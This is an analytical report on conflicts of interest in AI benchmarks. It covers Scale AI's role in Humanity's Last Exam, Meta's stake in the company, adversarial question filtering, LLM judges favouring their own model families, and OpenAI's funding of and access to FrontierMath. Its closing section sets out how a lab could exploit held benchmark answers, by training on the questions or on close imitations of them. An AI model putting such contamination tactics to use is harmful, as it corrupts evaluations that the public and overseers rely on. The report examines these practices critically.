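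Other studies, which usually test whether a judge favours its own family of models, find smaller or mixed effects. *Play Favorites* (2025) controls statistically for answer quality and still finds that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrate their own answers and those of their families. Two weaker Claude models showed almost no bias towards their own answers. The bias in the stronger models was about as large as a 0.02 difference in score between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which is small but could decide a close ranking.

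*Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares how much each judge prefers its own model family with how much other judges prefer that family. Google's Gemma favoured its own family by 3.80% and Meta's Llama by 2.63%, but Alibaba's Qwen favoured its own family 2.78% less than the other judges did. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews this research and warns that a simple comparison can make a judge look biased when its family's answers are in fact better, which is the problem with the 93 votes.

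Bias can affect individual judgements without changing a ranking much. Li and colleagues compared models' ranks on AlpacaEval 2.0, a leaderboard where GPT-4 is the judge, with their ranks on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), where people vote. Three Vicuna models, which learned from GPT-4's family of models, ranked on average only 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval 2.0. A similar study of a data vendor would compare its customers' ranks on its own leaderboard with their ranks elsewhere. The result would be hard to interpret if most of the leading labs were customers, because few others would be left to compare them with.

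### Fixed answers in HLE

Graders' preferences matter much less on HLE than in these experiments, because HLE's questions have fixed answers. The organisers tell o3-mini, which marks the responses, not to solve the problem itself or argue for any answer other than the stored one, so an elegant explanation earns no marks. Li and colleagues likewise found the least favouritism on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics, and more on writing and programming (one sentence in their paper states the reverse, apparently by mistake).

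Reviewers' taste could still have influenced which questions entered the exam. Phan and colleagues reproduce the instructions for reviewers, who were to look for "tough and interesting questions" in any field, including a few on film or television trivia. Reviewers from Scale AI's platform for training-data work may have found the kinds of problem they wrote for labs more interesting or easier to assess. If so, the exam would suit models trained on such problems. Nobody appears to have tested this. The outside contributors chose the topics, which limits how much the reviewers could have influenced the exam.

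Mistakes in the answer key could also favour a customer's model. HLE has many disputed answers, and if an expert gave the same wrong answer to both the exam and a lab, that lab's model would benefit. But HLE has nearly 1,000 contributors, so each could affect only a few questions, and a large advantage for one lab seems unlikely.

Training on similar tasks probably matters more. A lab that buys graduate-level maths and science problems is likely to do better on HLE, and part of the gain will be real knowledge. But a lab can't easily keep any advantage from a shared format to itself, because HLE's questions are public and other labs can ask any vendor for similar problems or write their own.

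### How filtering lowers the scores of chosen models

Question selection has a more predictable effect. HLE's organisers rejected questions that particular models could answer, which lowers those models' scores relative to other models of equal ability.

Suppose two models can each answer 300 of 1,000 candidate questions. They have 200 of these in common, so each can answer 100 that the other can't. The organisers test only the first model and reject the 300 questions it answers correctly. On the remaining 700, the first model scores 0% and the second scores 14%, even though they are equally able. The gap comes entirely from the 100 questions that only the second model can answer, so it would be smaller if the two models could answer more of the same questions.

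A model may answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. If its chance of answering correctly is *p*, a filter that tests it once and removes the questions it gets right will keep that question with probability 1 − *p*. A model with an even chance on each of 200 questions and no chance on the other 800 would average 10% on the full set. The filter would remove about 100 of the 200, and the model would then average about 50 correct answers on the remaining 900, or 5.6%. An equally able model with unrelated strengths would still average 10%. This is why the models in HLE's filter did not all score zero on the finished exam. Phan and colleagues also attribute the nonzero scores to inconsistent answers and lucky guesses, and acknowledge that the low scores are "partially by design".

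Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested this effect with 18 language models on four sets of questions. For each model in turn, they removed the questions that simple classifiers could answer using that model's internal representation of the text. Filtering with a strong model made the questions harder for nearly all the models. On one set where most models had scored between 80% and 90%, none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. But nearly every model fell in the ranking, often by several places, when the questions were filtered with that model itself, and none rose. The order of the other models also changed with the choice of filter. Filtering left a higher proportion of questions on which human annotators had disagreed, much as wrong answers helped questions get into HLE.

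HLE's procedure was slightly different, because contributors wrote new questions to defeat the models and could revise a question after a model answered it. Phang and colleagues examined two older benchmarks of this kind. On part of one, the model the writers had tried to defeat scored well below chance, while most others scored near chance. They caution that there were too few such benchmarks and target models to draw a firm conclusion.

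The first HLE scores fit this pattern only loosely. The table shows the scores Phan and colleagues report for questions without images, which every model could attempt.

| Model | Developer | In the filter? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | Yes | 2.3% |
| Grok 2 | xAI | No | 3.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | Yes | 4.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Google | Yes | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google | No | 6.6% |
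| o1 | OpenAI | Yes | 7.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | No | 8.5% |
| o3-mini (high) | OpenAI | No | 13.4% |

The four models in the filter average 4.8% and the other four average 7.9%, but most of the other four were newer and might have scored higher anyway. Grok 2 was outside the filter and still scored below Claude and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which were in it. This suggests that xAI, which Hendrycks was advising, gained little from having no model in the filter. DeepSeek-R1's lead over o1 is small enough to be due to chance, and even a larger lead would not have shown that R1 was the better model.

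The scores of OpenAI's two reasoning models show how hard it is to separate the filter's effect from real ability. In mathematics o3-mini scored 18.6% and o1 scored 7.4%, while in the humanities o1 scored 8.8% and o3-mini 5.2%. o3-mini may have been much better at mathematics, or o1 may have been nearly as good but scored lower because the filter had already removed the mathematics questions it could solve. If the organisers kept the rejected questions, they could investigate by testing both models on a sample of them.

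The filter also makes the exam appear harder. Phang and colleagues advise against measuring a benchmark's difficulty with the models used to filter it, but several of the single-digit scores that made HLE famous came from those models. Low scores benefit a data vendor, and filtering, a routine step in building the exam, lowered them even if nobody intended it to.

The filter worked against Scale AI's customers OpenAI and Anthropic, because both had models in it. For questions without images, four of the six models in the filter were OpenAI's, and a question that asked for an exact answer could pass only if all six got it wrong. OpenAI's models therefore had the most opportunities to lose questions that suited them, while DeepSeek and xAI had no models in the filter. The organisers seem to have picked leading models of the time, the obvious choice for making a hard exam. But a vendor could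 quietly help a customer by leaving that customer's models out of the filter.

Some benchmark makers avoid the problem by filtering with models that they do not plan to rank. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) does this for a test of social bias, using capable but slightly smaller models to develop the questions. For HLE, the effect has probably weakened as new models have replaced the ones used in the filter. But a successor that shares much of its training with one of those models may still have some of the same strengths, so the filter may have removed some questions that the successor would have answered correctly.

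## What did Meta's stake in Scale AI change?

In June 2025 Meta, one of the labs whose models Scale AI ranks, paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the company. O'Brien (2025), in *Meta ramps up AI efforts by paying $14.3 billion*, reports that the deal valued Scale AI at over $29 billion. Alexandr Wang, Scale AI's chief executive and one of HLE's three senior authors, left for Meta with a small group of colleagues to work on what it calls superintelligence, but kept his seat on Scale AI's board. Jason Droege, the chief strategy officer, became interim chief executive.

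Meta had been buying data from Scale AI since 2019, and both Meta and Amazon invested in it in May 2024, a few months before the call for HLE questions. Two companies whose models HLE would test therefore owned small stakes in Scale AI while it was helping to build the benchmark. The 2025 deal made Meta's stake very large. Scale AI said it would remain independent, but also that the deal would "substantially expand" its commercial relationship with Meta.

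### Who controls Scale AI?

Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025) describes Meta's holding as a minority, non-voting stake. Meta therefore benefits if Scale AI does well but has no say in electing its board, so on paper it cannot tell the company what to do.

Newcomer's *Scale AI's Alexandr Wang in the Driver's Seat With Meta Deal*, written before Meta completed the purchase, reports that Meta would transfer its voting rights to Wang, who had not previously had voting control. The claim comes from one unnamed person, and neither company appears to have confirmed it. It is compatible with the Axios account, since Meta would have no votes either way. But if every share carries one vote and Wang casts the votes for Meta's 49%, he needs only a little over 1% more for a majority, whereas control stays with the other shareholders if Meta's shares carry no votes.

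Wang has considerable influence even if the report is wrong. In July 2026 Scale AI (2026) called him "Founder and Chairman of the Board" when it announced that the board had appointed Francis deSouza as chief executive. In December 2026 Wang was still chair and was also Meta's chief AI officer, according to *Meta-backed Scale AI hires former Spotify CFO Paul Vogel* (Estrada, 2026). Meta's chief AI officer therefore chairs the company that ranks Meta's models. The chair of a company this size probably doesn't decide how to test a model on HLE, but the employees who make that decision know he works for Meta and might hesitate to publish something that embarrasses him.

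### The labs that cut back

Google was Scale AI's largest customer and had planned to pay it about $200 million in 2025. Reuters' *Exclusive-Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal, sources say* (2025) cites five unnamed sources who said Google now planned to cut ties. Verdict, citing Reuters, reports that Google spent $150 million with Scale AI in 2024, about 17% of Scale AI's $870 million revenue.

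Other labs reportedly pulled back too, though the evidence is thinner. *Google reportedly plans to cut ties with Scale AI* (Ha, 2025) reports that Microsoft was looking to do so, and *Google To Split With Scale AI After Meta Deal* (Rana, 2025) adds xAI. Fortune (2025) reported a week after the deal that OpenAI was phasing out its work with Scale AI. But Ha notes that OpenAI had supposedly decided this months earlier, and that its chief financial officer had said it would keep Scale AI as one of many vendors. The Meta deal may have hastened OpenAI's departure without causing it.

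The labs worried mainly about their own secrets, not about benchmarks. A lab that orders thousands of organic chemistry problems reveals that its next model is weak at the subject, and its instructions to annotators show how it wants the model to behave. Fortune describes a concern that Meta could learn about its rivals' development work in this way.

Droege tried to reassure customers in Bloomberg's *Scale AI CEO Stresses Startup’s Independence After Meta Deal* (2025), saying of Meta that "there's no preferential access that they have to anything". Taken literally, "anything" includes HLE's private questions, but he was talking about how Scale AI treats its customers. An interim chief executive's assurance is also weaker than a written rule about who may see what, and Scale AI doesn't appear to have published one for HLE.

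The departures made the conflict of interest more lopsided. While Scale AI sold data to most of the leading labs, favouring one would have risked its business with the others. It has less to lose by offending customers that have left. Scale AI still claims many of the major labs as customers, but Meta is the only one Estrada names. The other three customers he names are the accountancy firm EY, the Mayo Clinic and the US Department of War.

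Two things weaken the incentive to favor Meta's models. Meta owns nearly half of Scale AI, so a scandal over a rigged leaderboard would reduce the value of its $14.3 billion investment, and a few extra points on HLE would hardly be worth that. Scale AI is also becoming less dependent on data sales. Dina (2026), in *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO*, reports that its AI applications business was on track to overtake its data business within 18 months. The applications business helps hospitals and banks use other companies' models, which gives Scale AI good reason to look neutral between them.

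### What could the deal affect in HLE?

The deal gave Meta no advantage on the public questions, which every lab could already download with their answers. The organisers had declared the exam final ten weeks before the deal, so any influence on the original exam would have to come through the private questions, the leaderboard or later decisions about corrections.

Scale AI seems to have kept its access to the private questions. In March 2026 it launched Scale Labs, a larger research division built on SEAL, its earlier evaluation group, and the HLE leaderboard moved there. In a notice on that leaderboard, Scale AI calls the private questions that went into HLE-Rolling, an updated edition of the exam, "our held out set". The Center for AI Safety released HLE-Rolling, so both organisers apparently still help manage the private questions. Neither appears to have published a list of who can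 see them, or to have explained whether people who left for Meta kept their access.

A copy of the private questions could defeat the check for memorised answers, though it would not directly raise a model's score on the leaderboard, which uses only the public questions. Suppose a model can answer 30% of the questions without memorisation, but has memorised enough public answers to score 45%. On a private set of 500 questions, it should score about 30%, and the 15-point gap would reveal the memorisation. To close the gap, the lab would need the model to memorise the same share of the private answers, about 21%, or 107 questions. A small leak could therefore hide a large amount of memorisation.

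A lab that had already seen the private questions now in HLE-Rolling would also have a direct advantage when that edition came out, until its competitors had time to train on them too. There is no evidence that Meta had any private questions. The organisers have published no private-set results for any lab, so Meta also lacks the most obvious way to show that its scores are sound.

Scale AI has more direct control over the leaderboard. It decides which models to test, how soon after their release, and with what settings. The settings can matter a good deal. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, published in *Nature*, reports that accuracy rose steadily as models generated more text while reasoning, up to about 16,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and then fell. A tester could favour one model by giving it the best setting and leaving its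 rivals on their defaults, even though all the published scores would be accurate.

Corrections leave similar room for judgement. On an exam of 2,500 questions, 25 corrections that all happened to favor one model would raise its score by one percentage point. Outside researchers have found hundreds of faulty questions and answers in HLE, so whoever maintains HLE-Rolling has many corrections to choose from. The Center for AI Safety seems to have more control over corrections than Scale AI does, which reduces the risk from Meta's stake. However, the Center's director has advised xAI, so the Center has a link to another competing lab.

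In September 2026 the two organisers also released HLE-Diamond, a refined subset of 1,000 questions. Choosing the questions required a great deal of judgement, and this time the organisers did it while Meta owned nearly half of Scale AI. Meta's Muse Wonder scored 39.0% on the subset, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 80.2% and models from OpenAI and Google each scored over 70%. Muse Wonder might have scored even lower on a different selection, so its low score doesn't prove that the choice was neutral, but significant favouritism towards Meta should have produced a better result.

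### How have Meta's models scored?

A direct way to look for favouritism is to compare Scale AI's scores for Meta's models with another evaluator's. Both are available for Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta released in April 2025. A wiki article on Humanity's Last Exam that credits its figures to Scale AI gives the model 5.68% in February 2026. *Llama 4 Maverick on Humanity's Last Exam*, by the AI evaluation company LayerLens, gives it 6.2%.

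On the full exam, these scores amount to 142 and 155 correct answers. Scale AI's margin of error is 0.91 percentage points, so chance could easily account for the 13-question difference. Scale AI's score is also the lower of the two, whereas favouritism would have made it the higher. LayerLens is not an ideal source, since it ranks the model "98 of 97", but Meta has published the model's weights (the numbers needed to run it), so anyone with enough computing power can repeat the test.

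Llama 4 Maverick is a weak test of Meta's influence, however. It came out before the deal, and by autumn 2026 it ranked 46th of 55 on Scale AI's leaderboard, so there would have been little point in raising it a place or two. Scale AI would have more reason to favour Muse Spark, the first model Meta released after Wang took charge of its AI work.

No such comparison is possible for Muse Spark. The available copies of Scale AI's leaderboard from autumn 2026 show the scores but hardly any of the model names, so it is unclear whether Muse Spark is listed or how it scored. There seems to be no independent run of the model on HLE. The only scores are Meta's own, collected by two websites. The directory There's An AI For That lists 42.8%. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* lists 58.4% for a mode called Contemplating, in which the model could use tools such as web search.

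| Model | HLE score | Who ran the test | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.68% | Scale AI | No tools |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 6.2% | LayerLens | – |
| Muse Spark | 42.8% | Meta | Step-by-step reasoning |
| Muse Spark (Contemplating) | 58.4% | Meta | With tools |

Meta's two scores for Muse Spark differ by almost 16 points because it tested the model under different conditions. The higher score would top Scale AI's leaderboard, where the best model had 54.8%, but Scale AI tests models without tools. Zoom also warns that search engines have indexed copies of HLE, so a model with web access might find the answers. If Scale AI gave Muse Spark a score of, say, 45%, that could reflect either honest testing or slight favoritism. To find out which, an outsider would have to run the same model with the same settings. That is harder than it was with Llama 4, because Meta has not released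 Muse Spark's weights and outsiders can test it only on Meta's terms.

The rankings of Meta's rivals give a little more evidence. In February 2026, eight months after Google reportedly decided to leave Scale AI, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest score in the wiki article's table, at 45.9%, followed by models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Scale AI evidently did not push a departing customer down the ranking, or at least not far enough to take it out of first place.

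The main table of scores in the *Nature* paper includes no Meta model, even though Llama 4 Maverick's score was on Scale AI's leaderboard by August 2025. The most likely explanation is that the organisers wanted a short list of well-known models, since the table has only eight and also leaves out xAI's. The omission still spared Meta some embarrassment, because Maverick scored lower than most of the models in the table.

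### The declaration in *Nature*

The *Nature* paper shows how a formal disclosure process handled the deal. The journal received the manuscript on 7 May 2025, 36 days before Meta's deal with Scale AI. It accepted the paper on 25 November 2025 and published it online on 28 January 2026.

The published version lists Scale AI as the affiliation of both Wang and Summer Yue, who was the company's director of research during the project. It acknowledges support from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety and includes the statement "The authors declare no competing interests." It doesn't mention Meta's stake.

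Wang's affiliation is correct, although he had worked at Meta for seven months by the time of publication. Under the rule of Nature Portfolio, which includes *Nature*, an author's primary affiliation should be the institution where most of the work took place, and an author who has since moved may add a current address (quoted in University of Edinburgh guidance, 2025). Wang did his work on HLE as head of Scale AI, so the rule allowed him to add Meta but did not require it.

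The declaration of interests is harder to defend. In 2018, *Nature* and its sister journals defined a competing interest as a secondary interest, financial or non-financial, that "could directly undermine, or be perceived to undermine" the objectivity of a publication, according to a note by the Czech National Library of Technology. The definition covers professional relationships with organisations. The detailed rules may have changed since then, but under this wording the authors had several interests to declare. Scale AI sold training data to labs whose models the paper ranks. Wang sat on Scale AI's board and worked for a competitor of those labs. Scale AI had also said that its employees would share in the proceeds of the Meta deal, so some of the paper's authors may have received money that came from Meta.

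The publisher's other journals routinely ask for this kind of information. Springer's *Competing Interests* gives sample declarations for authors who own stock in a company, advise one, or sit on a board without pay. These are not *Nature*'s own rules, but they show that the publisher considers it normal to declare such ties and does not imply wrongdoing.

There are some excuses. The paper has around a thousand authors, and the two who corresponded with the journal, Long Phan and Dan Hendrycks, both worked at the Center for AI Safety. They may have submitted the declaration in May and never looked at it again. Careful readers could also see from the author list and acknowledgements that Scale AI had helped make and pay for the exam.

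But the authors had time to update the declaration, because they revised the paper after the deal. The revised version includes results for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and cites work from October 2025. The acknowledgements also omit what Scale AI sells and the fact that a lab had bought nearly half of it. The declaration was already incomplete when the journal received it in May 2025, before the deal, because Scale AI was selling data to the tested labs at the time.

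## What did OpenAI buy from Epoch AI, and who was told?

Scale AI's role in HLE was public from the start, despite what the declaration in *Nature* left out. But when Epoch AI released FrontierMath in November 2024, it did not mention OpenAI, which had commissioned the problems and owned them. OpenAI's name appeared about six weeks later, and Epoch AI explained what the company had received a month after that.

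### From the pilot to the clarification

Nat Friedman, an investor and former chief executive of GitHub, funded a pilot of the benchmark, as Epoch AI later disclosed in a footnote. OpenAI then commissioned 300 problems. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to name the company publicly. It asked before the November release but didn't get permission in time, and released the benchmark anyway. It could have waited, since unpublished mathematics problems would not have lost much value in six weeks.

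On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced o3 and said it had solved 25.2% of FrontierMath, when no earlier model had solved more than 2%. Epoch AI, which had received permission shortly before, added an acknowledgement to the fifth version of its paper the same day. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* quotes it: "We gratefully acknowledge OpenAI for their support in creating the benchmark." "Support" could have meant a grant, free computing time or advice. A reader would not have guessed that OpenAI owned the problems and had many of the solutions, which mattered far more for judging o3's score.

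Those facts came out in January 2025, after a contractor for Epoch AI who used the name Meemi posted a complaint on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write. Meemi objected that Epoch AI had not told the mathematicians about OpenAI's involvement. Meemi had also heard second-hand that OpenAI held the problems and answers. A running summary of the replies by bruce, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, shows that by 19 January Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, had confirmed both the funding and the access. Elliot Glazer, its lead mathematician, had said that he believed OpenAI's report of o3's score but that Epoch AI could not vouch for it yet.

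The story reached the business press on 21 January, when *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025) reported that OpenAI had not answered when asked whether it had used the problems to train o3. Around 24 January, Epoch AI published its clarification, giving the main terms of the deal. It did so only after a contractor had complained in public, though it may always have meant to explain the terms eventually.

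### The terms of the agreement

Neither organisation appears to have published the contract or the price, so most of what outsiders know comes from Epoch AI's description. The terms in the table come from the clarification, except the promise about training, which Besiroglu described in his reply to Meemi.

| Subject | What the two organisations agreed |
|---|---|
| Ownership | OpenAI owns the 300 problems it commissioned, including those whose solutions it does not have |
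| Access | OpenAI receives the statements and solutions, except for 50 problems of which it receives only the statements |
| Testing | Epoch AI may test any developer's models on the problems and publish the results |
| Sharing | Epoch AI may not give the questions or answers to anyone else without OpenAI's written permission |
| Publicity | Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission before it could disclose OpenAI's involvement publicly |
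| Contributors | Epoch AI could tell them that an AI company was sponsoring the work |
| Training | OpenAI would not train its models on the material (a verbal promise) |

The testing clause is the best one for readers of the leaderboard. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has no right to approve results before they appear, though a company that pays for a benchmark might well want one, so Epoch AI can publish a result in which a Google model beats OpenAI's.

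The sharing clause raises more concern because it makes OpenAI's access exclusive unless OpenAI consents to sharing. If a competitor such as Anthropic asked for the same problems and solutions to run its own tests, Epoch AI might think the request fair but would need OpenAI's permission to agree.

Epoch AI points out that clients normally own the work they commission. That is true of commissioned software, and it would be true of 300 problems that OpenAI wanted for private use. It suits a public benchmark less well, because the scores are only useful if people outside the company believe them. OpenAI could have paid for the problems and let Epoch AI own them, much as a charity pays for a study without owning the data.

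### The promise not to train

Besiroglu wrote that the two organisations had "a verbal agreement that these materials will not be used in model training". It is odd that OpenAI's promise not to train on hundreds of problems was only verbal, when Epoch AI needed written permission to show one of them to a rival lab.

A verbal promise can still bind the people who make it, but they may later disagree about what it covered. "Training" might mean only feeding the problems to a model, or it might include other uses that help improve one. Staff also leave, and their successors may not know about the promise.

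One FrontierMath contributor doubted that putting the promise in writing would make it much more reassuring, because outsiders would have no obvious way to check whether OpenAI had kept it, and people often train on data without noticing. Both points are fair, but a written promise would still have settled the wording and given an employee who saw a breach something definite to cite. It would also have been a small burden for OpenAI if the company meant to keep its word.

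There is no public sign that the two organisations have since put the promise in writing. *Thinking Machines* (2025), a survey of AI and mathematics whose authors consulted Epoch AI's website in December 2025, still describes it as a verbal agreement. In a notice to mathematicians who might contribute to Tier 4, Epoch AI wrote that OpenAI has access to the problems "for evaluations", which gives the purpose of the access but doesn't explicitly ban training.

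OpenAI's account comes mainly from Nat McAleese, one of its researchers. According to bruce, McAleese said the company had not trained on FrontierMath or used it to guide the development of o1 or o3, and had downloaded the problems long after finalizing o3's training data. His statement is more specific than the promise, but it covers two models that already existed and commits OpenAI to nothing for later ones.

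OpenAI also has a selfish reason to keep the promise, because training on the problems would ruin an expensive test of its own models. *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle*, a critical post on LessWrong, makes this argument and concludes that OpenAI probably did not train on the problems. The argument holds only while the problems are worth more to OpenAI as a test than as training material, which could change once its models have solved most of them.

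### Was there a held-out set in January 2025?

Epoch AI's staff gave different impressions of whether the held-out set, whose solutions OpenAI would not receive, already existed. In his first reply, Besiroglu wrote that a held-out set unseen by OpenAI "enables us to independently verify model capabilities", and the present tense suggests that it did exist. Glazer wrote at about the same time that Epoch AI was still developing the set, and a few days later Epoch AI said in its clarification that it was "finalizing" a set of 50 problems.

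Glazer's version is almost certainly right, since the clarification agrees with it. The benchmark as a whole was also unfinished. Epoch AI lists 180 problems in the version dated 26 November 2024 and 300 in the one dated 28 February 2025. Besiroglu may have been describing the plan, or a partly complete set. The difference mattered because Epoch AI could have used a finished set to check o3's score within days. Without one, anyone judging the score that month had to rely on OpenAI's claim.

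The set was also less secret than the first descriptions implied. Glazer had said that Epoch AI would be able to test o3 on problems OpenAI had not seen before. Under the published terms, OpenAI was to receive all 50 problem statements but not the solutions.

The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, called this an illusion of a held-out set. He argued that every problem in the set must be solvable, so OpenAI could hire other mathematicians to solve the 50 or pay the original authors for their solutions. He compared OpenAI to a rich pupil who gets the exam in advance and has plenty of time to prepare with tutors, while everyone else sees the questions on the day.

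Romer is right that money would not have stopped OpenAI. Specialists can solve these problems in hours or days, so a lab could have bought 50 solutions for a trivial part of its budget. But it would have had to cheat deliberately and involve outside mathematicians, any of whom might have talked, whereas a lab could carelessly train on solutions already on its computers. Withholding the solutions therefore protects fairly well against accidents, but much less well against a lab determined to cheat.

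Romer was also too pessimistic in predicting that OpenAI would never let Epoch AI assess o3 independently. Epoch AI later retested the model.

He also described the 50 problems as additional to the ones OpenAI already had, but later figures suggest they were part of the 300. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, published before the corrections of June 2026, reports that OpenAI had all 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and the solutions to 237 of them. The other ten of the 300 were public. Epoch AI was withholding 53 solutions, slightly more than it had announced.

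Epoch AI withheld more from OpenAI in Tier 4, the harder set that OpenAI commissioned afterwards. OpenAI had the statements and solutions for 28 of the 48 private problems, but neither for the other 20. Romer's objection doesn't apply to those 20, because OpenAI could not hire anyone to solve problems it had never seen.

### What the mathematicians knew

More than 60 mathematicians wrote problems for FrontierMath. Two job advertisements seem to be for the project. One, Effective Altruism New Zealand's *Question Writer, Math Benchmark (Contractor)*, offers full-time contributors $2,000 a month plus a bonus for each question, starting at $300 for the easiest, so five easy questions in a month would have earned someone $3,500 in total. The advertisement lists a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad as an example of a useful qualification, and the pay was not lavish for people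 with that sort of record.

Contributors signed non-disclosure agreements that covered only the problems, The Decoder reports, so anyone who knew who was paying was free to say so. To prevent leaks, Epoch AI also told contributors not to discuss the problems by email or use Overleaf, an online tool for writing up mathematics, or Colab, one for running code, according to Meemi. Most contributors believed that their work would stay private and that only Epoch AI would use it, Meemi wrote. This was a natural conclusion, since they had been keeping their problems off Google's servers and had no reason to suspect that another AI company would get a copy.

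Epoch AI has given different explanations for not telling contributors about OpenAI's funding. Meyer reports that Besiroglu first said the contract had prevented Epoch AI from disclosing the funding any earlier. According to the clarification, however, the contract did not prevent Epoch AI from telling contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work.

Both statements can be true if the contract barred Epoch AI from naming OpenAI but not from disclosing that it had a corporate sponsor. This fits with Besiroglu's remark that Epoch AI had told some of the mathematicians that a lab was providing funding, without saying which one. The contract would then explain why nobody heard OpenAI's name, but not why many contributors never heard that a lab was involved. Epoch AI concedes that it should have told them more systematically. Even those who knew about a sponsor could hardly have guessed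 that it would own their problems and receive their solutions.

In a comment on *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle*, one contributor recalled that the project clearly had an industry sponsor, though this was only implied, and that OpenAI was the obvious guess. This mathematician thought the work did more for AI capabilities, relative to safety, than their other research, and drafted an email withdrawing. They never sent it, and later felt that staying had been the right decision.

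The contributor's reservation is the main reason people have given why others might have declined. Some mathematicians who took part worry about the dangers of advanced AI. They may have been glad to help outsiders measure what models can do, but not to give a leading lab a tool that could help it build better ones. Pay is another reason. Slashdot's *AI Benchmarking Organization Criticized For Waiting To Disclose Funding from OpenAI* describes Epoch AI as a non-profit funded mainly by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. A mathematician might accept $300 for a problem from an organisation like that but expect much more from OpenAI.

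It is hard to say how many contributors would have refused. Most of the claims are second-hand, and the contributor who came closest to leaving had already guessed the sponsor and stayed. Epoch AI had also presented FrontierMath as a way to test the limits of AI in mathematics, so contributors who thought of it as a safety project were partly relying on their own assumptions. Another commenter doubted that refusals would have changed much, since OpenAI could have hired mathematicians directly with little delay. Even if that is true, people are entitled to know whom they are working for.

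### The money, the access and the secrecy

Much of the criticism mixed together three complaints: that Epoch AI took OpenAI's money, that it gave OpenAI the problems and solutions, and that it hid both facts. These complaints differ in how serious they are and in how well Epoch AI can answer them.

Epoch AI explains taking OpenAI's money by citing the expense of the benchmark, the other funders it had approached and OpenAI's expertise. It adds that working with industry sponsors gives a benchmark more influence in the field. The claim about expense is plausible. Effective Altruism New Zealand's *Senior Mathematician, AI Benchmarking* advertises a post at $200,000 a year for an estimated seven months, or about $117,000. Paying only the lowest bonus for all 300 problems would have added $90,000, bringing the total to $207,000 before the monthly payments, the higher rates for harder problems,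 and the checking.

A large foundation could have afforded several times that amount, so the cost alone doesn't show that the money had to come from a lab. Epoch AI did not name the funders it approached or say why they didn't pay, which makes this part of its defence hard to assess. But few of its critics seem to have minded the funding itself. In the discussion of *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle*, a commenter saw no problem with a safety organisation taking money from a lab as long as it did not claim otherwise. The post's author agreed but asked for much more openness.

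The access is harder to defend because it gave one lab something its competitors lacked. The best argument for it in that discussion was about cost. The commenter estimated that OpenAI spent around $400,000 on computing for ARC-AGI, a small sum for OpenAI but enough to pay two or three researchers at Epoch AI. Labs may therefore have to run some of the tests themselves if the public is to learn what the best models can do.

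This argument justifies giving OpenAI the problem statements, but not the solutions. OpenAI could have run o3 on its own computers and sent the answers to Epoch AI for marking, as it would have to do for the 50 held-out problems anyway. Marking would have taken little effort, since a program checks the answers. But OpenAI would have had to wait for Epoch AI each time it tested a new version of a model, and being able to test whenever it liked may be a large part of what it was paying for.

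Epoch AI has since sold a lab something useful on different terms. It is the sole owner of FrontierMath: Open Problems, a separate collection of unsolved mathematical questions, and sells access to the programs that check proposed solutions. Anyone may buy this access, though only OpenAI had done so. Epoch AI might not have been able to insist on such terms in 2024, when it was less well known and needed the money to make the original benchmark at all.

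Epoch AI accepted the complaint about secrecy, but it did not apologise for taking the money or for letting OpenAI own the problems. Besiroglu wrote that it should have fought from the start for the right to disclose OpenAI's role, especially to the mathematicians. In the clarification, Epoch AI also admitted that it had communicated poorly. It promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to publish both without being asked. It also said it was contacting the existing contributors individually.

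OpenAI shares the responsibility, because Epoch AI was waiting for its permission. The AI critic Gary Marcus told Fortune that OpenAI had presented o3 in a "manipulative and disgraceful" way, designed to make it look closer to human-level AI than it was. No public evidence establishes that intent. He also wanted OpenAI itself to explain the business arrangement and say whether it had trained on the material directly or indirectly, which was more useful than the accusation. A researcher has answered part of the training question in a tweet, but almost all the public information about the arrangement still comes from Epoch AI.

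OpenAI may have had an ordinary commercial motive for the secrecy. Labs dislike revealing what data they buy, as Scale AI's customers showed after the Meta deal, and competitors would have learned something about OpenAI's work from an order for 300 very hard mathematics problems. This motive would also fit the timing of the disclosure, since OpenAI had less to hide once it had announced o3.

From 20 December, Epoch AI was free to name OpenAI, and it did so in its paper, but according to Meemi it still did not write to the mathematicians. The Christmas holidays may explain some of the delay, though a short email to about 60 people would have been enough. Many of the mathematicians seem to have learned who had paid for their work from a forum post four weeks later.

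## What can a lab gain from holding a benchmark's answers?

OpenAI promised not to train its models on FrontierMath, but a lab that holds a benchmark's answers can benefit from them in several other ways. Most are ordinary steps in developing a model, so they are hard to forbid and even harder to detect.

### Training on the questions or on imitations

The most direct use of a benchmark's answers is to put them, along with the questions, into a model's training data. This contamination can happen by accident, for instance if someone copies a folder of test problems into a much larger collection of training data.

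A lab can also train on close imitations of the test problems. It could ask a mathematician or another model to write ten variants of each problem that use the same trick with different numbers. The training data would then contain no test questions but would cover most of what the test requires. The original solutions make such variants easier to write and check.

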